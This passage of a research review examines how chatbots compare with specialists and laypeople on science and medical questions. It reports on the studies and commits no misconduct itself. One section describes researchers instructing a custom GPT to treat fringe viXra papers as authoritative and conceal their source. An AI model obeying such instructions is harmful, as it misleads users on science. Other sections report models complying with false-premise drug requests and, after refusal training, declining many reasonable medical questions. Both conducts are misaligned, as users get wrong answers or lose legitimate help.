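| Vaccination for school | 95% → 97% | 90% → 94% |

Fulay and colleagues conclude that the trustee role generally brings votes closer to specialist consensus. The middle column supports this conclusion, but the support in the last column is much less clear. On a proposal to ban GM food, Claude Haiku's agreement with specialists fell from 99% to 14%, GPT-4o's from 85% to 63% and GPT-4o mini's from 66% to 3%. All three models had opposed the ban when asked for their own view.

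Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from a tendency to score any proposal higher if it passes. Claude Sonnet didn't show this tendency and moved towards the specialists on all five reversed wordings. Fulay and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini wasn't capable enough to give stable scores, but that wouldn't explain the drop for GPT-4o.

The researchers also used ten topics without a specialist consensus, such as immigration, abortion and the minimum wage. On these topics, the trustee role moved votes towards the model's default position. Agreement with the default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Across the four models, the share of votes for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%, and the share for eating less meat to help the environment rose from 65% to 96%.

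The models' defaults were more often liberal than conservative, so Republican voters lost the most when models acted as trustees instead of delegates. On contested topics, the votes a model cast for Republicans matched its own default 19% of the time as a delegate and 62% as a trustee. For Democrats, the figure fell from 92% to 86%. The trustee instruction moved Republicans' votes towards the scientific view of carbon emissions and towards a liberal view of immigration, and the method does not distinguish between these shifts.

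None of this shows what tuning does, because only the instructions changed. The simulated voters were also unrealistic. The models predicted that 78% of them would vote to allow GM food because it is safe, while only 37% of the public thought it safe in 2014. The questions and dates differ, but the simulated voters seem much closer to scientists' views than the real public was.

### Where specialists agree with each other

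In a much larger comparison, Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, gave 15 models 885 statements on which a panel of leading economists had already voted. The five possible answers ranged from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Gemini 3.0 Flash picked the economists' most common answer 64.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 63.6% and Grok 4.1, in last place, 45.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within one step of that answer 96.6% of the time.

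The models did better on questions where economists agreed than on questions that divided them, which is indirect evidence against a pull towards public opinion. Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ* cites research by Sapienza and Zingales, who found that economists differ most from the American public on the topics where they agree most with each other. A model that leaned towards the public should do badly on those topics.

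Gürdal and Torul did not compare the models with the public, and they told each model to answer as "an expert academic economist". Someone who asks the same question without that instruction might get an answer closer to public opinion. There don't seem to be similar tests on nuclear power or pesticides that compare chatbots with both the public and specialists.

The models hardly ever chose "strongly agree" (0.1% of answers, against 13.1% for the economists). Gürdal and Torul attribute this to tuning, although they tested only finished models. The models were cautious mostly in their wording. Excluding economists who abstained, about 57% of the economists' answers and 60% of the models' were on the "agree" side. But the models chose "uncertain" less often than the economists (12.5% against 26%) and rated their confidence higher, at an average of 7.5 out of 10 against 5.8.

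Models can also make it seem that specialists agree when they don't. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question, the median was 5% and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

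Averaging five answers from each model removed some of the variation, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. A person who asks three chatbots and gets "about 10%" each time could mistake this for three independent opinions. Kauk thinks the answers more likely reflect the same published surveys and similar tuning, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources. Newer models agreed with each other even more closely than older ones did.

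### Fringe physics in a custom chatbot

According to Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, models usually give the mainstream answer in technical fields because mainstream science dominates the text about those fields. The team set out to show how easily someone could change this. They use the term "malignment" for promoting misleading views with the methods normally used to make models acceptable.

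Two physicists on the team picked ten papers on each of two topics from viXra, an online archive of alternative theories. The first was the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force and that no accepted theory can derive. The second was gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime that the LIGO observatory first detected in 2015. The team loaded each set into a custom version of ChatGPT running on GPT-5.1. They told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to give references that led back to viXra.

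They then asked five questions about the constant and six about the waves. One question was whether the constant could be expressed using the Madelung constant, a number from the physics of crystals. Ordinary ChatGPT replied that there was no known relationship, while the fringe version said yes and offered a formula. On gravitational waves, the fringe version accepted that LIGO had detected something but described the signals as vibrations of a field or the vacuum, not of spacetime. The physicists scored the ordinary answers between 6 and 10 out of 10, averaging nearly 8, and the fringe answers between 0 and 2.

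Both versions used the same trained model, so preference tuning did not cause the difference between them. The errors came from the viXra papers and the team's instructions, which the fringe version followed. The team's non-physicists say they could not have told the good answers from the bad ones without help. Lay users may have the same trouble, but the team didn't test any.

### Knowledge that specialists pass on in person

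Collins and colleagues argue more generally that scientists learn which papers to ignore and which colleagues to trust mainly by talking to each other over many years. Little of this gets written down, so a model trained on text cannot learn it.

Collins, a sociologist who has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, put two questions to several models. One was about an unusual "breathing" wave, and some models gave bizarre suggestions that ignored basic facts about the detectors, such as their fixed orientation. The other asked for a paper announcing that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two models flagged that a neutron star cannot be that heavy, and none flagged that the signal's frequency would be too low for LIGO.

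These failures only weakly support the claim. The limit on a neutron star's mass and a formula for the signal's frequency are both in textbooks, so a model could work out the problem from published text. For a black hole that doesn't spin, the signal reaches about 4,400 hertz divided by the total mass in solar masses just before the two objects merge. Here that is about 4.4 hertz, and LIGO detects very little below 10 hertz. The prompt also asked for a paper about the discovery, so the models may have gone along with a false premise that they could have caught if asked whether the discovery was possible.

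Collins and colleagues don't name the models in this test, and GPT-5.1 already has successors. A stronger model should be better at noticing an impossible frequency, which requires only published physics and a calculation. Better reasoning would help less with something nobody has written down, such as a research group's private doubts about a rival's equipment. Published text still contains some clues to such doubts, because scientists rarely cite work they don't take seriously.

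The fringe chatbots couldn't test how well a model judges papers, because their instructions prevented them from using their own judgement. A fairer test would mix the viXra papers with mainstream ones, remove the names and sources, and ask a current model which physicists would take seriously. To test for unwritten knowledge, the researchers would also need disputes that specialists had settled among themselves but not yet in print.

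### How broadly chatbots read a finding

A chatbot can side with scientists on GM food and still interpret research less cautiously than they do. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and chatbots interpret sentences such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Linguists call these sentences generics because they make general claims without specifying how many people or cases they cover.

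The researchers took 18 findings from psychology and medicine and wrote each one three ways, as a generic statement, in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "the study suggests". They showed these to 192 laypeople with at most an undergraduate degree, 240 people with higher degrees, and two chatbots, which gave 50 sets of ratings each. All three groups rated how widely each finding applied and how credible it was on five-point scales. The table shows how the other groups' ratings of the generic statements differed from the laypeople's.

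| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Laypeople gave higher ratings than specialists, and the chatbots gave higher ratings than laypeople. Peters and colleagues had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings. People with higher degrees in other subjects didn't differ clearly from laypeople, so the specialists' caution may come from knowing the field rather than from education in general, although these groups were small.

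The chatbots differed when asked how best to report a finding. Among people who expressed a preference, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the plain generic. DeepSeek also chose "this study suggests" most often (56%), but ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time. In one reply, it explained that hedging can make a result harder for non-experts to interpret.

Raters who like clear, confident answers could have taught ChatGPT this style. Another explanation, suggested by Peters and colleagues, is that developers may train models to rely on scientific sources to reduce misinformation. That would explain both the good answers on vaccines and GM food and the overreliance on a single psychology experiment. Peters and colleagues tested only finished chatbots, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

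The ratings also don't show who was right, because there was no reference standard for how widely each finding applies. Decades of trials support the claim about statins, and DeepSeek often cited such background knowledge. There is probably less evidence that "musicians and actors hold stronger growth mindsets", another of the 18 findings. Equally high ratings for both would be a better sign of a chatbot's overconfidence than a high average.

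### When specialists cannot settle the question

Specialist consensus is a good standard for only some of these questions. Scientists can measure how much fluoride reduces tooth decay, but they have no special authority on whether a government should add it to water that people can't easily avoid. Whether to build nuclear plants also depends on how people weigh cost, climate and the small chance of a serious accident, so a chatbot that disagrees with most scientists about building them is not necessarily wrong.

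Models often take a side on contested questions. In *MillStone* (2025), a study of how open-minded language models are, the models were almost unanimous by default on issues including climate change and school vaccine mandates, but also vegetarianism, medical aid in dying and voting rights for people with felony convictions. The public is far from unanimous on assisted dying, and specialists have no consensus that the models could have copied. The study's list of these issues leaves out those that divided the models, so it can't show how common such agreement is.

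A consensus among specialists can also be wrong, or weaker than a summary of it suggests. A tester can allow for this by recording when specialists held a view and how many held it. In the 2014 survey, 68% of scientists thought food grown with pesticides was safe, so an answer that took the majority's side would still have been wrong if it presented scientists as unanimous.

The specialist consensus that GM food is safe covers products already on sale, and specialists want each new one tested separately. The generic statement "GM food is safe" leaves out this limit, and a chatbot that applies it to every future crop goes further than the specialists do. An accurate answer would give the narrower claim and let the user decide whether shops should have to label GM food.

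## Medical advice judged by patients and by doctors

Over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to an OpenAI figure cited in the journal editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). Most of them can't check the answers, but doctors can, so researchers can compare what laypeople approve of with what is correct.

In these comparisons, laypeople rated inaccurate answers nearly as highly as accurate ones, and a fluent explanation made them more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Still, chatbots' answers are often as accurate as doctors', and some of the worst results come from poor communication between people and chatbots rather than gaps in the models' medical knowledge.

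### Ratings from people who cannot check the answer

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer the public, and had a language model answer them too. Four other physicians then rated whether each of the model's answers was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). From these ratings, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

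The model was text-davinci-2, a 2022 version of GPT-3 that predates ChatGPT, so the 44% figure should not be applied to current chatbots. The experiment is still useful as evidence about the people who judged the answers.

In the main experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. The researchers drew the answers at random from 30 by doctors and 60 by the model, of which 30 were high-accuracy and 30 low-accuracy. The ratings below the first row are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

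| Rating | Doctors | Model, high accuracy | Model, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

The low-accuracy answers scored at least as high as the doctors' on every measure in the table, although only the difference in understanding was statistically significant. The high-accuracy answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' on validity, trust and completeness, but not on willingness to follow the advice. Participants only imagined being the patient, so the study doesn't show what they would have done with a real illness.

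In one published example, someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The model's answer was that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". A layperson could easily mistake that cautious wording for good judgement.

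The 87% figure covers people's acceptance of doubtful answers as well as wrong ones, because an answer fell into the low-accuracy group even if three physicians replied "maybe" and one "yes". The four physicians also knew that a machine had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues gave the answers to six other physicians without naming the source, the accuracy ratings for the model and the doctors did not differ significantly. Three of the original four had rated the model's answers as clearly less accurate. Some of the "low accuracy" labels may therefore reflect prejudice against AI.

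The doctors' answers were also a weak standard for comparison. They were about as long as the model's, but some look hastily typed, and one on taping fingers is full of misspellings and broken sentences. Participants who preferred the model may have been reacting to the careless writing.

In a separate experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than chance, but rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. In a third experiment, telling people that a doctor had written the answers increased their trust in the model's high-accuracy answers but had no clear effect on their trust in the low-accuracy ones.

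### A good explanation of a wrong diagnosis

Shekar's participants had only the answer to judge by. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured people's own accuracy before and after they saw an AI's advice. The study was led from Columbia University and MIT and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

In the study's first part, 623 laypeople looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They also saw an image classifier's verdict on each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that everyone saw ten correct verdicts and two wrong ones. Some participants saw only the verdict and the classifier's confidence, while others also got a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret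 images.

The table shows how much each kind of advice changed laypeople's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What came with the verdict | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* gives the bottom row as "about 13%" and "about 21%". Most of that effect came from the verdict, since a wrong verdict caused a 14.6-point loss even without an explanation. The written explanation added 4.8 points to the benefit of a right verdict and 6.5 points to the harm of a wrong one.

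People were still better off with the explanations overall, because the classifier was usually right. Ten right verdicts and two wrong ones give an average gain of

(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7 points

which matches the figure that Xu and colleagues report. Verdicts without explanations gained 4.8 points. If the effects stayed the same size as the classifier got worse, written explanations would do more good than harm until its accuracy fell to about 61%. This calculation treats all errors as equal, though, and missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole.

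The classifier made the diagnoses and GPT-4V explained them, so when the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V argued for the wrong answer. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that one half did not match the other, although features like this don't always mean cancer. The fault lay in how the researchers had connected the two systems. They acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may also have encouraged a confident tone.

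In the second part, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Wrong advice barely affected their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. But their task was much harder than that of the laypeople, who had started at about 70% accuracy. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much.

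A comparison with 320 medical students is fairer because they did the same task as the physicians. A larger share of students than of physicians answered correctly only when the AI did. This supports the idea that experience helps people resist bad advice, although the difference was modest.

The physicians resisted less when they saw the AI's diagnosis and a written explanation before making their own. The share who deferred to it in this way rose by 19 percentage points. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the researchers suggest people commit to a diagnosis first and see the AI's afterwards. That order reduced deference in most groups, but average final accuracy was about the same either way.

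### What these participants would reward

Neither team trained a model, so any conclusion about preference tuning is an inference. The ratings in Shekar's study suggest that feedback from people like the participants would slightly favour accuracy. The model's high-accuracy answers scored 4.26 for trust and its low-accuracy ones 4.06. If the ratings follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution with the reported spread, a randomly chosen high-accuracy answer would score higher for trust than a randomly chosen low-accuracy one about 56% of the time.

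With β = 0.5 in the formula from the start of this reference, a 56% preference for the accurate answer multiplies its odds by about 1.6. A model that began with 44% low-accuracy answers would end up with about 33%. If raters chose the accurate answer 70% of the time, the figure would be about 13%. Training on lay raters like these would therefore reduce low-accuracy answers, but much less than training on raters who could recognise errors.

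The model differed most clearly from the doctors in how well people understood the answers, with its low-accuracy answers understood far better than the doctors'. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to reward clear writing more than medical accuracy. Clearer writing would be useful when the content is right, but it would also make errors more convincing.

The skin experiment suggests a similar problem with explanations. There were only two possible diagnoses, so any drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong meant an equal rise in agreement with it. Written explanations therefore raised agreement with the AI by 13.4 points when it was right and by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Raters who approve what they agree with would reward a model for explaining itself whether it was right or wrong. Wen and colleagues saw something similar in training, when their tuned model learned to argue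 better for wrong answers.

Medical chatbots may not have learned from such ratings, because companies can employ doctors as raters or give lay raters a reference standard, as Wu and colleagues did with their passages.

### Requests that contain a mistake

Acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug, so nobody can truthfully explain why one is safer than the other. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) sent five models requests that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs. The requests covered 50 drugs, and the researchers had found in earlier work that these models could match the names almost perfectly.

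GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 94% of them. Llama 3 70B, the best of the five, rejected only 21. The models could match the names, so lack of knowledge does not explain their compliance.

A patient who didn't know the two names meant the same drug could get such an answer without trying to trick the chatbot. The models may have answered this way because they learned to do what users ask.

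Adding permission to refuse to the prompt helped, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 then rejected just over 60% of the requests. With a further reminder to recall the facts about the drugs, they rejected 94% and explained why, while Llama 3 70B rejected 92% and GPT-4o mini 62%. Llama 3 8B also began to refuse most requests, but usually without giving the correct reason. Ordinary users are unlikely to add such reminders, since someone who knew to ask whether two drugs were the same would have little need for them.

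Chen and colleagues then trained two of the models on 300 examples of mistaken drug requests paired with clear refusals. On cancer drugs that were not in the examples, GPT-4o mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, and it gave the right reason 79% of the time. Llama 3 8B's rose from 30% to 99%. Both models also became better at rejecting similar mistakes about singers, writers and places, so they had learned something more general than a list of drugs.

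The training made the models less likely to carry out reasonable requests. Out of 20, GPT-4o mini now carried out 15 and Llama 3 8B only 12. The researchers conclude that the models did not become too quick to refuse, partly because they always explained their refusals. Twenty requests is a small test, but a chatbot that refused a quarter or more of reasonable medical questions would not be very useful.

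The team attributes the original behaviour to training for helpfulness, including RLHF. That is plausible, but they did not test any model before and after preference tuning, and training on example answers that always comply could have taught the same habit. The experiment does show that a small amount of further training can largely remove the habit, whichever stage of training caused it.

With other false premises, the model has no correct fact to recall. Cha's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* describes a team that invented an eye condition called bixonimania in 2024 and put fake studies of it online. One of the studies stated that it was made up. Within weeks, chatbots were telling users about the condition. Developers rarely retrain a model that quickly, so the chatbots may have found the studies through web search. If so, the error came from the search software and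 an unreliable source, and better raters would not have supplied the missing fact.

Some patients want reassurance more than information. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of a person who fears they have caught HIV from a door handle. A chatbot may soothe them while treating the fear as reasonable and listing unlikely ways it could come true. A therapist would try to help them discover that the fear is wrong. The paper links the chatbot's response to training on human ratings, but it makes a clinical argument and does not test the link. A frightened patient might well give the soothing answer a thumbs-up, even if it made the disorder worse.

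The editorial on AI health advice gives two examples of unsafe answers that probably have different causes. In one, chatbots suggested, without considering the patient's history, that heartburn was probably harmless. Patients may reward that kind of answer. In the other, chatbots recommended that infants drink water. Few people would prefer that answer for being pleasant, so missing or misapplied knowledge seems a better explanation.

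### When people describe their own symptoms

A chatbot that can give good medical advice can still fail to help the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. Each person played a patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to name the conditions they suspected and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

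Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

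| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's messages to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using chatbots. If a third of the chatbot users had succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time. People using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

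The first drop in the table happened mostly because users left out information. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of these, the user added more symptoms later. A doctor would normally ask about the missing symptoms, because patients don't know which ones matter.

The second drop happened after the model had given a useful suggestion. Chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. The participants' final lists were hardly better, at 38.7%, so people were not good at picking out the right suggestion. Many participants received a correct suggestion and didn't use it, which is almost the reverse of overtrust.

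The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. A chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that a slight change of wording would lead to the opposite advice.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without real users would have predicted the problem. Models could score above 80% on relevant medical exam questions while people using them succeeded less than 20% of the time. When a second language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did, and its scores for each scenario had no relationship to real people's scores.

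The data come from August to October 2024, and newer chatbots may be better at asking for details. Real patients would know their own symptoms better than someone who has just read about them, though they might be more frightened. The trial does not show what preference tuning contributed. If raters judge only one reply, they may prefer an immediate diagnosis to a question about other symptoms, but the researchers did not test this.

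### How accurate recent models are

Two papers in April 2026 led to headlines about chatbots failing at medicine. One of them, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026, *JAMA Network Open*), tested 21 models on 29 cases from the professional edition of the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case went step by step from possible diagnoses to tests, a final diagnosis and treatment. The newest models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, came out in late 2025.

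Cha reported that the models "got it wrong 80 per cent of the time". That figure applies only to differential diagnosis, in which a doctor lists the conditions that could explain the symptoms. An answer failed if it left out any correct condition or included any wrong one. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%.

Both numbers can be true because a nearly complete list still counts as a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that a question offers ten possible conditions and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It will get the whole list right with a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so it will fail about 80% of the time.

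Rao and colleagues argue that models settle on one diagnosis too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open. The failure rate alone doesn't establish this, because listing one condition too many also counts as a failure. But models did much better on the final diagnosis, when they had all the test results. That is worrying for patients at home, who usually have symptoms but no test results.

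The team also combined the five parts of each case into one score. They plotted a model's accuracy on each part as a point on a five-sided chart and compared the area inside the points with the largest possible area. With accuracies a₁ to a₅ in order around the chart, this gives

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

Grok 4 came first with a score of 0.78, which does not mean 78% accuracy. A model with 88% accuracy on every part would score about 0.77. The score also depends on the order of the parts around the chart. A model with 50% accuracy on two parts and 100% on the other three scores 0.65 if the two weak parts are next to each other and 0.60 if they are not. In practice, the new score ranked the models almost exactly as ordinary accuracy did.

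Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and models built for step-by-step reasoning averaged 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the rest. The researchers turned off web search and any optional reasoning settings, so the results may understate what users would get from the same models.

The other paper, by Tiller and colleagues in *BMJ Open*, tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), two specialists rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly). Cha writes that one in five of the wrong answers was dangerous, but by HealthDay's figures, the highly problematic answers were a fifth of all answers and about two-fifths of the problematic ones.

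Headlines such as CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* omit how the researchers chose their questions. They deliberately picked subjects that attract misinformation, such as vaccines, stem cells and nutrition, and wrote questions meant to strain the models. For example, they asked how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, which presupposes that it has some. The chatbots refused only 2 of 250 questions, and Grok's answer on COVID vaccines described a debate on matters where specialists largely agree.

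These results seem to conflict with the good answers models gave to direct questions about GM food and school vaccination. The wording may explain much of the difference, as it did with the two names for one drug. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) points instead to training data, which includes social media and forums but only the 30% to 50% of published studies that are freely available. The researchers did not compare training stages, so they can't say how much preference tuning contributed.

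Neither paper shows how well a chatbot released in the autumn of 2026 would perform. Rao's is the better guide because it includes newer models and ordinary medical cases. However, its models answered from complete descriptions written by doctors.

### Where chatbots match or exceed doctors

On some written questions, chatbots make fewer mistakes than specialists. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, a comparison of answers about weight-loss surgery, 17.34% of the specialists' answers and 5.36% of the chatbots' were incorrect. About 2.7% of the chatbots' answers were potentially harmful or misleading, compared with 9.84% of the specialists'. ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 gave no incorrect answers, while 12.5% of Llama's were incorrect.

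That study also counted answers as incorrect if they left out key information. This may favour chatbots, which can write a full answer to every question without getting tired, but a patient who needs that information still benefits from a fuller answer.

Chatbots have also done well at diagnosing from pictures. *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis* cites a test with 263 paediatric residents and specialists and 61 multiple-choice cases of childhood rashes. ChatGPT and Gemini both scored above the range estimated for the typical specialist. In the paper's own test of 15 cases, ChatGPT's first diagnosis was right in 60%, Gemini's in 80% and Grok's in 86.7%. Each chatbot answered each case only once, so repeating the test could easily change the ranking.

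The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* similarly describes studies in which GPT-4 and other models equalled or beat mental health professionals on written cases. As in the Oxford trial, a model given a prepared case does not have to do the difficult work of getting the details from a patient.

The skin experiment is better evidence that AI advice helps people, because it measured their own decisions. The advice raised laypeople's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, mostly by helping them recognise harmless moles. The accuracy of physicians' first diagnosis rose by about 21 percentage points. The researchers had trained the classifier to work about equally well on light and dark skin, and its advice narrowed the gap in laypeople's accuracy between the two from 3.2 to 1.7 points.

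Chatbot use is harder to evaluate outside experiments. Cha cites a 2026 survey of about 5,600 American adults in which a quarter used chatbots for health information. Of those users, 14% said they had skipped seeing a doctor or other provider because of what the AI told them. Some may have avoided a pointless appointment and others may have delayed treatment they needed, but the survey cannot distinguish between the two.

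Explaining a document a doctor has written may be one of the safer uses. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, over 97% of the models' explanations of medical terms in radiology reports received the top score. The models were worse at conveying how certain the radiologist was. On this, 6.2% of GPT-4o mini's answers were inaccurate and 31.5% were ambiguous or incomplete, while 92% of Grok's were fully accurate. A patient who pastes in a report also avoids much of the trouble people had in the Oxford trial, because a radiologist has already decided which details matter.

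## Doctors and therapists as raters

If laypeople cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, developers could ask specialists to rate the answers instead. Researchers have tried this in medicine and mental health. Doctors recognise dangerous errors that patients miss, but they disagree with each other more than one might expect. If they write a marking scheme in advance, it catches only the errors they thought of.

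### How HealthBench scores an answer

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well chatbots answer medical questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic conversations covering 26 specialties. Each conversation ends with a message the chatbot must answer.

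The doctors also wrote the marking criteria for each conversation. BiopharmaTrend's *OpenAI introduces open benchmark to assess AI performance in realistic healthcare scenarios* reports 48,562 criteria, about 185 per doctor. A criterion is a statement that is true or false of an answer, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance". It is worth between −10 and +10 points, positive for things a good answer should contain and negative for errors and dangers.

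GPT-4.1 does the marking, deciding for each criterion whether the answer meets it. As Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) explain in *JHealthBench-L*, the score for one conversation is

score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

Suppose a user asks about taking paracetamol for a mild headache. The criteria and answers in this table are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Right dose | Right dose plus codeine | Double dose |
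|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says when a headache needs urgent care | +7 | Met | Met | Met |
| Warns that other medicines may contain paracetamol | +5 | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Recommends codeine or another opioid | −8 | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Score | | 7/12 = 58% | 4/12 = 33% | 7/12 = 58% |

The answer that adds codeine includes both useful warnings but loses 8 points for the opioid. The double-dose answer loses no points because no criterion covers the dose, even though its single dose of 2,000 mg is twice the usual adult maximum.

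OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored 61% on the sample of 500 HealthBench questions used in *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026). A later edition, HealthBench Professional, came out in April 2026. It covers consultations, documentation and medical research, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership).

OpenAI claims that GPT-5.4 beats doctors on the new edition even when the doctors have unlimited time and web access, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI made both the model and the test. Both o3 and GPT-5.4 have successors, so neither result describes the best current chatbot.

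### How far doctors agree on the marks

OpenAI also had doctors mark some of the answers to check GPT-4.1's marking. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 doctors and cites OpenAI's figure for GPT-4.1's agreement with the doctors, a macro F1 of 0.709. This is the F1 score used for crop advice, calculated separately for "met" and "not met" and averaged. Doctors compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the topic, so GPT-4.1 agreed with a doctor about as well as another doctor would.

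Doctors gave different verdicts in 22.5% of cases. Agreement in the other 77.5% sounds high, but some of it is luck. Doctors marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who said "met" at random that often would agree in about 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is roughly 0.36. Hisada and colleagues got 0.51 when Japanese doctors marked answers against criteria revised for Japan. Those doctors agreed slightly less often (75.6%), but their verdicts were split more evenly between "met" and "not met", so less of their agreement was due to chance.

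Which doctor did the marking accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so the doctors did not disagree mainly because some were stricter than others. Missing information mattered more, as doctors disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out something they needed to know, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Uncertainty in the medicine itself made almost no difference, with disagreement in 13.4% of cases.

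A doctor marking a chatbot's answer can't ask the patient a question, so two doctors may imagine different patients. But Borgohain and Mariathas could trace only about 3% of the variation in disagreement to this kind of uncertainty, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

### Errors that leave the score unchanged

Markers can agree on how to apply criteria that miss important errors. To test for such gaps, Farrow and colleagues took answers written by o3 and had another model insert one error into each. The 13 types of error included a wrong dose, a drug that is unsafe for that patient, and advice to wait with a condition that needs treatment. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80.3% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

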